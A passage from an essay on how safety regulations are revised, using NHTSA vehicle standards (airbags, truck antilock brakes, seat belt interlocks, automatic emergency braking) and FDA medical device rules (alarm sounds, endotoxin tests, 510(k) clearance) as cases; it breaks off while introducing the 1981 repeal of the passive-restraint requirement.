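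The table compares the deaths attributed to airbags with the estimated lives saved. The first two rows come from NHTSA's *The Safety Problem* and *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), and the last from Kahane. Investigators attributed each death to an airbag in a crash the person should have survived. The lives saved are statistical estimates.

| Counted up to | Lives saved | Children killed | Adults killed |
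|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 1996 | 1,664 | 31 | 20 |
| February 15, 1997 | 1,828 | 38 | 23 |
| End of 2004 (lives saved) and end of 2005 (deaths) | 16,905 | 166 | 98 |

Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the benefits and harms were unevenly distributed. Most of the people saved were drivers. By February 1997, passenger airbags had saved an estimated 189 people and killed 40, nearly all of them children. For children up to about age ten, an airbag raised the overall risk of dying in a crash. Of the 21 drivers killed by airbags, ten were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

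The number of children killed by airbags also rose quickly as passenger airbags became common. NHTSA counted one death in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 in the first ten and a half months of 1996. It estimated that the airbags of the time would kill 128 children a year if every car and light truck had them, unless designs or habits changed.

### Twenty-five years of warnings

Researchers simulated the danger airbags posed to children in laboratories by the early 1970s. NHTSA weighed the risk in a 1980 report and concluded that airbags would, on balance, protect small children. In 1991, as passenger airbags began to spread, the agency warned parents never to put a rear-facing seat in front of an airbag. It later required warning labels, and in 1995 it allowed switches to turn off the passenger airbag in vehicles with no room for a child seat in the back.

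A Ford engineer told an SAE meeting in April 1995 that forceful airbags were injuring people and that gentler ones would struggle to pass the unbelted test. He suggested lowering the test speed to 25 mph. In October, NHTSA started a campaign to move children to the back seat. By the end of the year, it knew of 30 people killed by airbags, 13 of them children. It proposed easing the test in August 1996.

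In September 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, urged NHTSA to test passenger airbags with child dummies, including some sitting out of position. Its follow-up letter, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), called for tests with a dummy the size of a small woman. A General Motors researcher had told the board that an effective dummy of that size had been available for some time. NHTSA replied that the newer dummies were useful for research but not yet consistent and durable enough for a standard. The legal requirement that tests be repeatable therefore delayed a more realistic test.

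How much of the blame belongs to the test is debatable. NHTSA pointed out that the standard had never specified the design of an airbag. Carmakers could have set the bags to fire only in more severe crashes, or used inflators with two levels of force, which NHTSA had mentioned in its 1984 decision, but they chose not to. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also argued that the standard did not prohibit gentler inflators. But the test did encourage forceful bags. The quickest remedy was to use less gas, and NHTSA accepted that many cars would then fail the barrier test.

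### An easier test that saved children

On January 6, 1997, NHTSA proposed two ways to allow weaker airbags. It could raise the limit on chest acceleration, or it could let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test, in which a machine slows all or part of a car from 30 mph without crashing it. NHTSA chose the sled test and issued the final rule on March 19, effective the same day.

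The carmakers' association had designed the sled test. The first version of the test spread the deceleration over 143 milliseconds, and NHTSA found that a car could pass it without an airbag. The final version shortened the deceleration to 125 milliseconds and added limits on neck injury that cars could meet only with an airbag. It was still gentler than the barrier crash for a typical car of the 1990s. NHTSA admitted that it was also less realistic, because a sled test does not crush the car or simulate a crash at an angle.

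NHTSA expected weaker airbags to cut the number of children killed by airbags by about 44 percent. It also expected them to protect some adults less well, with estimates ranging from 0.3 to 2.8 percent more deaths among correctly seated adults and up to 15.6 percent more among unbelted passengers. The Center for Auto Safety and a parents' group opposed the change, partly because of the added risk to these adults. NHTSA answered that young children cannot judge the risk for themselves, while adults can fasten their belts. It also feared that the public would reject airbags if they kept killing children in minor crashes. NHTSA made the sled test temporary while it worked on a permanent solution.

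The proposal became law in ten weeks, while the adaptive headlamp rule took more than three years. Both rules gave carmakers a new option without requiring a new device, and industry had already written a test for each. NHTSA accepted the industry's airbag test despite its known faults but insisted on designing its own for headlamps. The most likely reason for the difference is that investigators could identify each child killed by an airbag, but nobody can identify a pedestrian who would have lived if a driver had seen further. Support from carmakers, insurers and most safety groups also helped the airbag proposal.

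Carmakers moved just as quickly. Models that used the sled test for the whole 1998 model year made up about 70 percent of sales. By the start of the 1999 model year, the share using the test was about 99 percent.

Kahane later compared cars certified with the sled test with cars that had first-generation airbags.

| Deaths compared | Difference with sled-certified airbags | Range of uncertainty |
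|---|---|---|
| Children under 13 killed by an airbag in a low-speed crash | 83 percent lower | Not given |
| Front-seat children under 13, all frontal crashes | 45 percent lower | 30 to 56 percent lower |
| Drivers, all frontal crashes | No difference | 5 percent lower to 4 percent higher |
| Front passengers 13 and over, all frontal crashes | 5 percent lower | 13 percent lower to 5 percent higher |

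The first row compares 15 deaths with 75, or about 62 and 353 deaths per billion vehicle-years. Both groups of cars were on the road from 1998 to 2003, so the campaign to move children to the back seat cannot explain the difference unless owners of newer cars were much more likely to follow it. A few of the sled-certified airbags were unchanged, which would make the redesign look less effective than it was.

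The feared rise in adult deaths did not appear. Unbelted drivers had a 5 percent higher risk with the newer airbags, but that difference could be due to chance. The old test had led carmakers to use extra force that killed children and, as far as the crash data can show, did little for adults. Correcting this took only a 13 percent average reduction in the airbags' peak pressure.

In May 2000, NHTSA issued the permanent rule, which required advanced airbags that switch off for a child, inflate gently, or track how close a person is. Carmakers had to fit them in a growing share of new vehicles from September 2003 and in all new vehicles by September 2006. NHTSA also brought back the unbelted barrier crash test, but at 25 mph and with dummies the size of a small woman and an average man. The temporary fix came 17 months after the public campaign began, and the full one took almost 11 years.

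### Antilock brakes for trucks

Hard braking can make a truck's wheels lock and slide, and a tractor-trailer may then jackknife or stop responding to the steering wheel. An antilock system senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake so the tire regains its grip.

NHTSA's Standard 121 took effect for trailers in January 1975 and for trucks and buses in March. It required a truck to stop from 60 mph within a set distance, inside a 12-foot lane, without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The standard did not name antilock brakes, but most manufacturers told NHTSA that they could meet it only with them. In practice, this performance rule therefore required a technique that was new to mass-produced trucks.

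The shorter stopping distances also required much stronger front brakes. If the antilock system failed, these brakes could lock the front wheels or pull the truck to one side. A new truck with a failed antilock system could therefore be more dangerous than an old truck built without one.

The antilock systems often failed, as Judge Ely described in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), a lawsuit brought by a truck maker and two trade associations. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. A second check in March 1976 found faults in 48 percent of trailers. General Motors reported that 59 percent of the systems it checked were not working. These spot checks covered few vehicles, but their results were consistent with other complaints. Radio interference made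 some brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

NHTSA had repeatedly postponed the standard and relaxed the stopping distance from 217 feet in its first proposal to 293 feet in 1976. But it had not tested whether trucks on the road still met the standard, and it relied partly on a trial of just three tractor-trailers. Many faults appeared only after factories began mass production and trucks had been in use for a while, so tests of new vehicles could not have found them.

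In April 1978, the appeals court threw out the required stopping distances from 60 mph, which removed the need for antilock brakes and heavier front axles. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) says the agency interpreted the decision as also covering the limit on wheel lock in trucks and trailers. The judges agreed that trucks needed better brakes and that antilock systems would eventually make roads safer, but they objected to the timing, calling the standard "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect." NHTSA could restore the requirement once it had convincing evidence from vehicles in use.

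The court also found the test itself faulty because NHTSA had defined the slipperiness of the test track using a particular tire that nobody made anymore.

American manufacturers stopped developing antilock systems for heavy trucks after the decision. One of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year to about 500 in 1984. Sales would have fallen anyway once buyers no longer had to pay for the systems, which added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of a truck. The halt in development did more lasting harm because manufacturers stopped learning how to make the systems reliable.

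Europe is a rough comparison. By 1987, about 4.5 percent of trucks in Western Europe had antilock brakes, and their owners reported one or two failed components per thousand vehicles each month. Several European countries required antilock brakes on new models of heavy trucks from October 1991.

NHTSA ran its own trial from 1989 to 1991, with 200 truck tractors in ordinary service. Nineteen antilock components failed in two years, or about one for every ten tractors. The 1970s spot checks counted systems out of order at a given moment, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the improvement was obviously large. In separate track tests, trucks with antilock brakes stayed stable in every stop. The brakes improved stopping by as much as 47 percent for a tractor without a trailer, but by as little as 4 percent for a fully loaded truck.

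NHTSA restored the requirement in March 1995, after Congress ordered it to examine the subject. New tractors had to comply from March 1997, 22 years after the first standard took effect. If American regulators would otherwise have moved at the European pace, the failed rule accounts for about five and a half of those years. The rest of the delay was probably due to the time it took to develop dependable electronics.

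The first rule had left the technique open, but the second required an antilock system by name, defined as one that measures wheel rotation and adjusts the brakes in response. Makers of non-electronic alternatives objected because their products did not fit this definition. NHTSA replied that a pure performance rule would be impractical because it would need tests on dry, wet and icy roads, at many speeds and with many loads. It added one test for tractors, a stop on a slippery curve at 30 mph. The rule also required a warning lamp in the cab, and it no longer forced manufacturers to fit such aggressive front brakes. In this case timing mattered more than the form of the rule, since the first rule failed while the technology was immature and the second worked once it was dependable.

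### Seat belt interlocks

A seat belt interlock stops a car from starting until the people in the front seats have fastened their belts. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA required one in every new car that did not protect its occupants automatically. Few carmakers could offer airbags, so nearly all new cars had interlocks.

The interlock increased seat belt use. The researcher Leon Robertson observed drivers in several American cities and found that about 59 percent of those in 1974 cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only a warning light and a buzzer.

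Many drivers hated the interlock. Sensors in the seat could mistake a dog or a bag of groceries for a passenger, and a faulty interlock could leave someone stranded. Other people objected to the government deciding when they could start their own cars. Owners had the system disconnected, and Congress received many complaints.

In October 1974, about a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet a safety standard. The anger had been about interlocks, but Congress also barred the agency from requiring a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

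Carmakers could still add either device voluntarily. In the 2000 model year, Ford introduced a reminder that kept chiming at intervals after the first eight seconds. An early study found that 76 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore belts, compared with 71 percent of those without it. In 2003 a National Academies committee recommended that Congress lift the limit on reminders.

Congress eased the ban in July 2012, almost 38 years after imposing it. NHTSA may now let carmakers use an interlock to meet a standard, but it still may not require one. The same law removed the eight-second limit. In January 2025, half a century after the ban, NHTSA issued a rule requiring the milder technique, a front-seat warning that continues until people fasten their belts.

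The number of deaths the ban caused is hard to estimate. By 1996, 49 states required people to wear seat belts and about 61 percent of people did, so interlocks would have saved fewer lives by then. The ban probably caused the most deaths in the decade after 1974, before most of these laws existed. Interlocks might also have become less effective as more owners disconnected them.

### Automatic emergency braking

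Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their cars and light trucks. They met the last target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The standard was low, because a system qualified if it reduced the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

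NHTSA's Standard 127, issued in 2024 under the 2021 infrastructure law, is far more demanding. Cars must avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Major carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms, in which a car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind may run into it. The proposal would add a procedure for checking that a system detects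 its own faults and alerts the driver.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It said the 2024 rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. It also said the delay was hard to reconcile with NHTSA's efforts to speed up adoption of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) criticized the proposal the same day.

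The 90 percent figure does not refute NHTSA's point, because a system that slows a car by 10 mph may be far from able to stop it from 62 mph. But NHTSA's evidence is also thin, because it comes from preliminary tests of cars built about four years before the original deadline, and carmakers can improve quickly when they have a reason to. IIHS reports that they responded to the harder AEB test it introduced in 2024.

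Advocates cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule will save hundreds of lives a year. If that is right, the delay could lead to several hundred more deaths over the life of the two model years built to a lower standard, though fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway. NHTSA could reduce that number by keeping the 2029 date for the lower-speed and daylight tests that current systems can pass, and postponing only the rest.

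### Four errors and who corrected them

| Safeguard | What went wrong | Who stepped in | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | The test left out children and small adults | NHTSA | A temporary test 17 months after the public campaign began |
| Truck antilock brakes | The rule came before the systems were reliable in service | An appeals court | 17 years until NHTSA restored the requirement |
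| Seat belt interlocks | NHTSA misjudged how drivers would react | Congress | Almost 38 years until Congress eased its ban |
| Automatic emergency braking | The deadline may have assumed faster progress | NHTSA | A proposed delay of two years |

NHTSA could adjust the airbag test and keep the airbags. The court could only remove the brake requirement, and NHTSA then had to collect new evidence and start again. The interlock ban lasted longest because only Congress could change it, and few politicians would have gained by reviving a device that voters resented. Four cases cannot prove that agencies always correct errors faster, and the airbag change was unusually popular. But an agency that postpones or adjusts a faulty rule early may keep a court or Congress from removing it entirely.

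Detecting these errors also required different kinds of evidence. A trial with a few hundred trucks would have exposed the antilock failures of the 1970s, because around half the systems in the spot checks did not work. A trial with a few hundred drivers would probably have revealed how much people disliked the interlock. Airbags had killed 38 children by February 1997 in a country with about 27 million passenger airbags, so no trial of that size would have found the danger. Only crash tests with child-sized dummies could have measured that risk in advance.

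False braking by AEB systems may be similarly rare in any one car. But most new cars already have some form of AEB, so NHTSA can look for false braking in records from millions of vehicles before the stricter rule takes effect.

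## Medical device rules: alarm sounds, contamination tests and approval by comparison

In 2006, the IEC published a set of alarm sounds in IEC 60601-1-8, a standard for alarms in nearly all electrical medical equipment. According to UXPA's *Auditory Displays in Healthcare*, an article for usability specialists, nobody tested the sounds with representative users before they entered the standard. Researchers soon found their main fault, which was that people had trouble telling them apart. A trial with a few dozen nurses would probably have exposed this. The IEC recommended better sounds in 2020, but hospital monitors still play the old kind.

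### Eight melodies with one rhythm

The 2006 edition gave a short melody to each of seven kinds of problem, including heart, breathing and oxygen supply problems, and an eighth to problems in general. A high-priority melody has five notes, in a group of three and then a group of two, and the machine plays it twice. The heart alarm goes C, E, G, then G, C. The breathing alarm goes C, A, F, then A, F. The designers meant it to suggest the rise and fall of a breath, but many users did not hear the connection.

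All eight melodies share one rhythm, so a nurse has to tell them apart by pitch alone. Studies between 2006 and 2008 found that clinicians confused them even after repeated training, and that those with musical training did better. In 2008 Frank Block, who had led the design, wrote that the melodies needed replacing. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* (Ishida and Fujii, 2025) compared the frequencies in recordings of the alarms and scored the similarity of each pair, with 1 meaning the same pattern. Every pair of old melodies scored at least 0.99, while pairs of the newer sounds scored between 0.886 and 0.985.

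In practice, devices usually play the general alarm for every problem, according to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025). A nurse who hears it knows that something is wrong but has to look at the screen to find out what. If a patient's breathing slows and the oxygen level then drops, the second alarm sounds like a repeat of the first.

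### Heartbeats, breaths and rattling pills

An auditory icon is an everyday sound that suggests its meaning. The *Alarm Sounds Review* from AAMI, the American association that helps write the standard, describes a "lup-dup" heartbeat for heart problems and an inhale followed by a slow exhale for breathing. An early version of the alarm for drug delivery was the sound of a rattling pillbox.

In *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms* (2017), Edworthy, Reid and colleagues randomly assigned 194 people to learn either the official melodies or one of four new sets. A computer played each of ten sounds once while showing its name. It then ran ten rounds of all ten sounds in random order, and participants picked each sound's name from a list. The 45 people who learned plain auditory icons got about 80 percent right in the first round. The 44 who learned the melodies were still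 below 50 percent after ten rounds. Two other new sets, one imitating the rhythm of words and the other using simple sounds suited to cheap loudspeakers, came in between.

Nurses on a ward also need to know which bed an alarm is coming from. In a second experiment, 124 people sat inside a circle of eight loudspeakers and tried to identify which one had sounded. They picked the wrong loudspeaker for one in four of the melodies and one in ten of the icons, according to Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues in *Updating an International Medical Device Standard*.

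Clinicians did no better with the melodic alarms. *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified than standard melodic alarms* (2018) reports a test in a simulated intensive care unit, where each anesthesia provider took part twice and heard 32 alarms. The 2025 experiment by Edworthy and colleagues used only three sounds, which volunteers had to identify while watching for repeats in a stream of letters.

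| Experiment | Participants | Melodies or tones | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ten sounds, 2017 | 89 students and members of the public | Under 50 percent correct after ten rounds | About 80 percent in the first round |
| Simulated intensive care, 2018 | 20 anesthesia providers | 43 percent correct, in 15 seconds | 88 percent correct, in 12 seconds |
| Three sounds during another task, 2025 | 83 volunteers, mostly young women | 9.6 of 12 correct, in 3.6 seconds | 10.7 of 12 correct, in 2.9 seconds |

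The gap was smallest in 2025, probably because three sounds are easier to remember than eight or ten, and because the experimenters had altered the tones to make them more distinct. Overlapping alarms are harder. In *Experimental Evidence Shows That Auditory Icon Clinical Alerts Work Better Than Tones*, Edworthy (2025) reports scores of 0.59 out of 1 for pairs of icons and 0.20 for pairs of tones.

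Edworthy took part in most of this research, led the project to replace the melodies and now sits on the committee writing the next edition. Independent replications would help, although bias is unlikely to explain differences this large. More importantly, the experiments measured recognition rather than harm to patients. Edworthy and colleagues said they did not know for certain that easier learning matters in practice. If a nurse always checks the screen, a clearer sound may save only a few seconds.

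### New sounds in the standard, old sounds in the hospital

Edworthy's team involved the standards committees from the start. AAMI paid for the experiments, and the committees saw the results and decided what the team should test next. The committees chose a version of the auditory icons with a "pointer", a short burst of tones inside the everyday sound. Listeners can tell from the pointer that the heartbeat or breath sound is an alarm and how urgent it is.

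The committees planned to publish the change in 2019, but it appeared as an amendment in 2020, 12 years after Block called for new sounds. For much of that time there was no tested set to replace the melodies. Spoken alarms can outperform icons, but the committees considered them unrealistic because an international standard would have had to choose a language, probably English, and because patients and visitors would have understood every alarm.

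The University of Plymouth's *Combatting alarm fatigue in clinical care* notes that manufacturers could use the new sounds immediately because the team had made them publicly available. The standard also contains an equivalence clause, a provision that accepts another technique if the manufacturer shows it is at least as good. This one is slightly stricter, accepting a manufacturer's own sounds if they outperform the standard's sounds in tests that the standard describes.

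Yet five years later, patient monitors in ordinary clinical use still had no auditory icons, according to Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues (*User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms*, 2025). Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (*Anesthesia Providers' Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, 2026) still described alarm acoustics as largely unchanged in April 2026.

Philips, a large maker of patient monitors, introduced new alarms in 2024, but it chose gentler tones and apparently did not consider icons. Hunn and colleagues tested 77 anesthesia staff at a Zurich hospital before the change and again about four months after it. Most preferred the new sounds. The staff recognized high-priority alarms more often (89 percent, up from 81) but medium-priority alarms less often (62 percent, down from 81). Before the change they had mainly asked for softer sounds, and afterwards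 they mainly asked for clearer differences between priorities. Gasciauskaite and colleagues suggest that users who know only the existing kind of alarm may steer designers toward small improvements to it.

The standard helped create those habits. Edworthy and colleagues say tones became common because the standard recommended nothing else, because loudspeakers were poor and because users expect alarms to sound a certain way. The first two reasons mostly no longer apply. Hospitals also buy equipment piecemeal, so a ward that bought one monitor with icons would have to train its staff on both kinds of alarm for years. Farrell and Saloner described this burden on early adopters, and the new text did nothing to remove it.

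The new sounds could already be improved. In *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (2025), Shin, Grant and colleagues gave the pointer richer harmonies and a sliding pitch so that it could also show whether blood pressure was rising or falling. Listeners identified 90 percent of these alarms correctly, compared with 80 percent for the team's earlier design. The committee could include such a pointer in the fourth edition of the standard, but that would give manufacturers that have not yet adopted the 2020 sounds a reason to wait for the next set.

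### Rabbits, crabs and a cloned protein

Drug makers have had less freedom to change their contamination tests, because official books of drug standards, called pharmacopoeias, specify which test to use. One of the main dangers is endotoxin, a substance in the outer membrane of some bacteria. It can cause fever, shock and organ failure if it enters the blood. Sterilizing a drug may kill the bacteria but leave the endotoxin behind, so manufacturers have to test for it separately.

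The US Pharmacopeia adopted a rabbit test in 1942. A technician injects the drug into an ear vein of each of three rabbits and measures their temperatures for three hours. The drug passes if no rabbit warms by 0.5°C or more. If any does, the laboratory tests five more rabbits.

In the 1960s, Frederik Bang and Jack Levin developed a test for endotoxin from the blood of horseshoe crabs. Endotoxin activates Factor C, a protein in the crab's blood cells, which starts a chain of reactions that ends in a clot. The test is quicker than the rabbit test and needs no live animals in the laboratory. But *Comparison of LAL and rFC Assays* explains that it can give false positives, because harmless substances called glucans set off the same chain through another protein, Factor G.

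The recombinant test uses Factor C without the rest of the blood. Jeak Ling Ding and colleagues in Singapore copied the gene for Factor C from a horseshoe crab and had other cells produce the protein. *A Study on the Application of Recombinant Factor C (rFC) Assay* dates this work to 1997. Endotoxin activates the protein, which then splits an added chemical and makes it glow. Glucans have no effect because the test contains no Factor G.

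| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1942 | The US Pharmacopeia adopts the rabbit test |
| 1977 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets conditions for using the crab test instead of rabbits |
| 1980 | The US Pharmacopeia adopts the crab test |
| 1997 | Researchers produce recombinant Factor C |
| 2003 | The first commercial recombinant test goes on sale |
| 2012 | FDA guidance allows the recombinant test if the manufacturer validates it |
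| 2018 | The FDA approves the first drug whose maker uses it for final testing |
| 2021 | A European Pharmacopoeia chapter on the recombinant test, published in July 2020, takes effect |
| 2025 | A US Pharmacopeia chapter on recombinant tests takes effect in May; European drug texts stop requiring the rabbit test in July |

While the crab test was the only official one, a company could use another test if it showed that the results were equivalent or better. It usually had to do this for each product, since ingredients can interfere with a test. A company with 40 injectable drugs might therefore need 40 comparisons to switch from the crab test. The US Pharmacopeia also treated the official test as decisive in any dispute. If glucans caused a false positive in the crab test, the recombinant test would give a different result, and the company would have to explain why the newer result was correct.

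In 2019 the US Pharmacopeia proposed adding the recombinant test to its main endotoxin chapter. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and drafted a separate guidance chapter, as *Outstanding Contributions of LAL Technology to Pharmaceutical and Medical Science* records. This kept the extra validation in place. The European chapter also kept some of this validation, because a company whose drug had to pass the crab test still needed to show that the recombinant test gave comparable results.

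Experts who urged caution pointed to the crab test's decades of use on thousands of products. Laboratories also tend to check new tests with purified endotoxin, which may behave differently from the mixtures that bacteria leave in a factory's water. Some of the caution came from companies that sell crab tests, but the concern was reasonable. If a new test missed one contaminated batch in 1,000, a comparison using 300 contaminated batches would have about a 74 percent chance of finding no misses.

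Supporters proposed starting where the risk was lowest. *Saving the horseshoe crab* (2018) argued that manufacturers could immediately use the recombinant test on water and other common materials. Companies could do so without waiting for a pharmacopoeia, because existing guidance already allowed it. The paper estimated that the change would cut demand for the crab test by 90 percent and save about 100,000 crabs a year in North America. Some of its authors worked for a conservation group, which had an interest in the switch.

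Factor C entered the European pharmacopoeia 24 years after it was cloned and the US pharmacopoeia after 28. The delay in replacing the crab test was probably much shorter, since a cloned protein is not yet a proven test. Measured from the FDA's 2012 guidance, it was about nine years in Europe and 13 in the United States. The delay does not seem to have harmed patients, because the crab test worked. But it meant that crabs were still bled, which kills up to 30 percent of them, and that manufacturers still had to investigate false alarms.

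The rabbit test lasted longer partly because the crab test could not fully replace it. Rabbits react to many substances that cause fever, while the crab test detects only endotoxin. The European Pharmacopoeia could drop the rabbit test once laboratories had a test based on human blood cells, which also responds to the other substances.

### How the FDA clears a device by comparison

A drug maker that wanted to use recombinant Factor C had to compare it with the crab test. Most new medical devices that need FDA review in the United States go through a similar comparison, under a route named 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and tries to show that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it.

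| Question the FDA asks | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predicate legally on the market? | Next question | The manufacturer needs another predicate |
| Do both devices have the same intended use? | Next question | Not equivalent |
| Do they have the same technological features? | The FDA can clear the device | Next question |
| Do the differences raise new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions? | Not equivalent | Next question |
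| Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate? | The FDA can clear the device | Not equivalent |

The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the manufacturer. A device that fails the comparison can go through premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application. In 2017 the FDA cleared 3,173 devices through 510(k), or 82 percent of all the devices it cleared or approved.

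This difference favors familiar designs. Suppose a company could either slightly improve an existing drug pump mechanism or build a new one that would prevent more overdoses. It can clear the improved pump by comparison, but the new mechanism may raise new safety questions and could need trials that take years. Since 1997 the FDA has offered a middle route, called De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Once a device has passed, competitors can use it as a predicate for their own, so the first company bears much of the cost of making those comparisons possible.

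Approval by comparison can also preserve the weaknesses of older devices. When Congress created 510(k) in 1976, it let manufacturers use devices already on sale as predicates, although the FDA had never reviewed most of them. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate was dangerous or ineffective, the new device may be too. The paper cites an estimate that 4.3 percent of devices rely on a predicate that its maker had recalled.

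Small losses can add up over many comparisons. The law requires a device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but no test is perfectly precise. If each generation were 5 percent less effective than the last and the tests could not detect the difference, the tenth would be about 60 percent as effective as the original. This is a worst case, since devices can also improve between generations. But the FDA compares a device with its chosen predicate, which may be several generations removed from any device tested in a clinical trial.

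*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* shows how long these chains can be. It started with the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced their predicates back as far as public records allowed. The resulting family tree contained 477 meshes and 771 links between a device and a predicate.

One well-known chain of predicates began with ProteGen, a mesh sling for urinary incontinence. Its maker recalled it in 1999 after it injured patients. By then, the FDA had cleared another sling, TVT, with ProteGen as its predicate, and later meshes cited TVT. Trials have since supported slings of the TVT type, so a predicate's recall does not prove that a later device is bad.

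In 2005, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball moving in a metal socket, without a clinical trial. DePuy had relied on comparisons with several earlier hip implants, none of which could show how this combination of parts would wear. It recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years.

### Newer predicates and the case for 510(k)

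In November 2018 the FDA reported that nearly 20 percent of the devices it was clearing relied on a predicate more than ten years old. The figure reflects only the age of the predicate a manufacturer cites, and even a two-year-old predicate may closely copy a much older device. However, an old predicate may have the advantage of a long safety record.

The FDA proposed publishing a list of devices that relied on older predicates, to encourage manufacturers to choose newer ones. Since 2019, it has let makers of some well-understood devices meet performance criteria it sets instead of testing against a predicate. This removes the need to copy a particular product, but it works only where the FDA knows enough to set the criteria. In 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance advising manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or a recall caused by their design. For AI devices,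 the FDA can also clear a plan for changes before the manufacturer makes them.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing 510(k) because comparing a device with an earlier one cannot establish that either device is safe. The FDA disagreed and kept it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that experts still dispute whether the whole approach is unsound or only its use for risky or complex devices.

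The main defense of 510(k) is that it lets manufacturers make small improvements quickly. For example, Philips (2024) obtained 510(k) clearance for monitor software that contained its new alarm sounds. If every such change required a clinical trial, manufacturers would probably batch improvements together or leave them out, as makers of encryption modules did when each fix meant new testing. A narrow comparison is reasonable when engineers understand what has changed and can measure its effects in a laboratory. It did not suit the metal hip, because the important evidence was how the parts would wear inside people over several years.

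### Replacing the whole quality rule

The FDA also regulates how manufacturers design, make and check their devices. From 1996 it did this through its Quality System Regulation, which it wrote itself. Most other large markets relied on a similar international standard, ISO 13485, so a company selling both there and in the United States had to meet two similar sets of requirements.

The FDA announced in 2018 that it planned to adopt the international standard, ISO 13485. It proposed the change in February 2022 and issued the final rule in February 2024, and the rule took effect on February 2, 2026. The rule incorporates the 2016 edition of the standard by reference, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), and the agency changed its inspection procedure the day the rule took effect. Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024), a law firm's summary,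 says the FDA gave manufacturers longer to prepare than it had first proposed.

Replacing a whole system took eight years from the announcement. The United States has already gone longer than that without permitting camera mirrors on cars. It helped that many manufacturers already followed ISO 13485 for their foreign customers. They did not have to wait for competitors to move first, and the change could spare them from keeping two sets of procedures.

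The new text also added few requirements. The old regulation mentioned risk management explicitly in only one provision, on design, while ISO 13485 applies it throughout. An FDA spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition* said the agency did not regard this as an additional requirement. The old rule therefore probably did not keep out a better safeguard. Both rules are management-based, and a manufacturer could already have managed its risks more thoroughly under the old one.

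The rule cites the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which was already ten years old when the rule took effect. Citing a specific edition could cause a delay later. If ISO publishes a new edition, manufacturers may again have to follow one text at home and another abroad.

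## What slow revision protects

The steps that delay adopting a better safeguard also delay removing a good one. NHTSA has to follow the same rulemaking steps to drop a vehicle safety standard as to adopt one.

Whether slow revision does more good than harm depends on how often improvements and repeals come up and how many lives each affects. Suppose procedure delays every change by three years. Delaying a new safeguard that would save 100 lives a year leads to 300 deaths, while delaying the repeal of a rule that saves 500 lives a year prevents 1,500. With these figures, the delay saves lives overall if there is more than one attempted repeal for every five improvements.

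Firms also have more reason to invest in a safeguard if they expect the requirement to last. Suppose a supplier needs four years of sales to pay for a new factory. If the chance of repeal is 5 percent a year, the requirement has an 81 percent chance of lasting that long. At 30 percent a year, the chance falls to 24 percent. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study for NHTSA, assumes that carmakers start to respond when the agency proposes a rule, because they expect it to become final. In 1978, by contrast, manufacturers stopped developing antilock brakes for trucks after a court removed the need for them.

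### The repeal that the Supreme Court rejected

In 1977, NHTSA required cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Carmakers could use airbags or belts that fastened themselves. NHTSA estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In October 1981, before any car had to comply, the agency rescinded the requirement.

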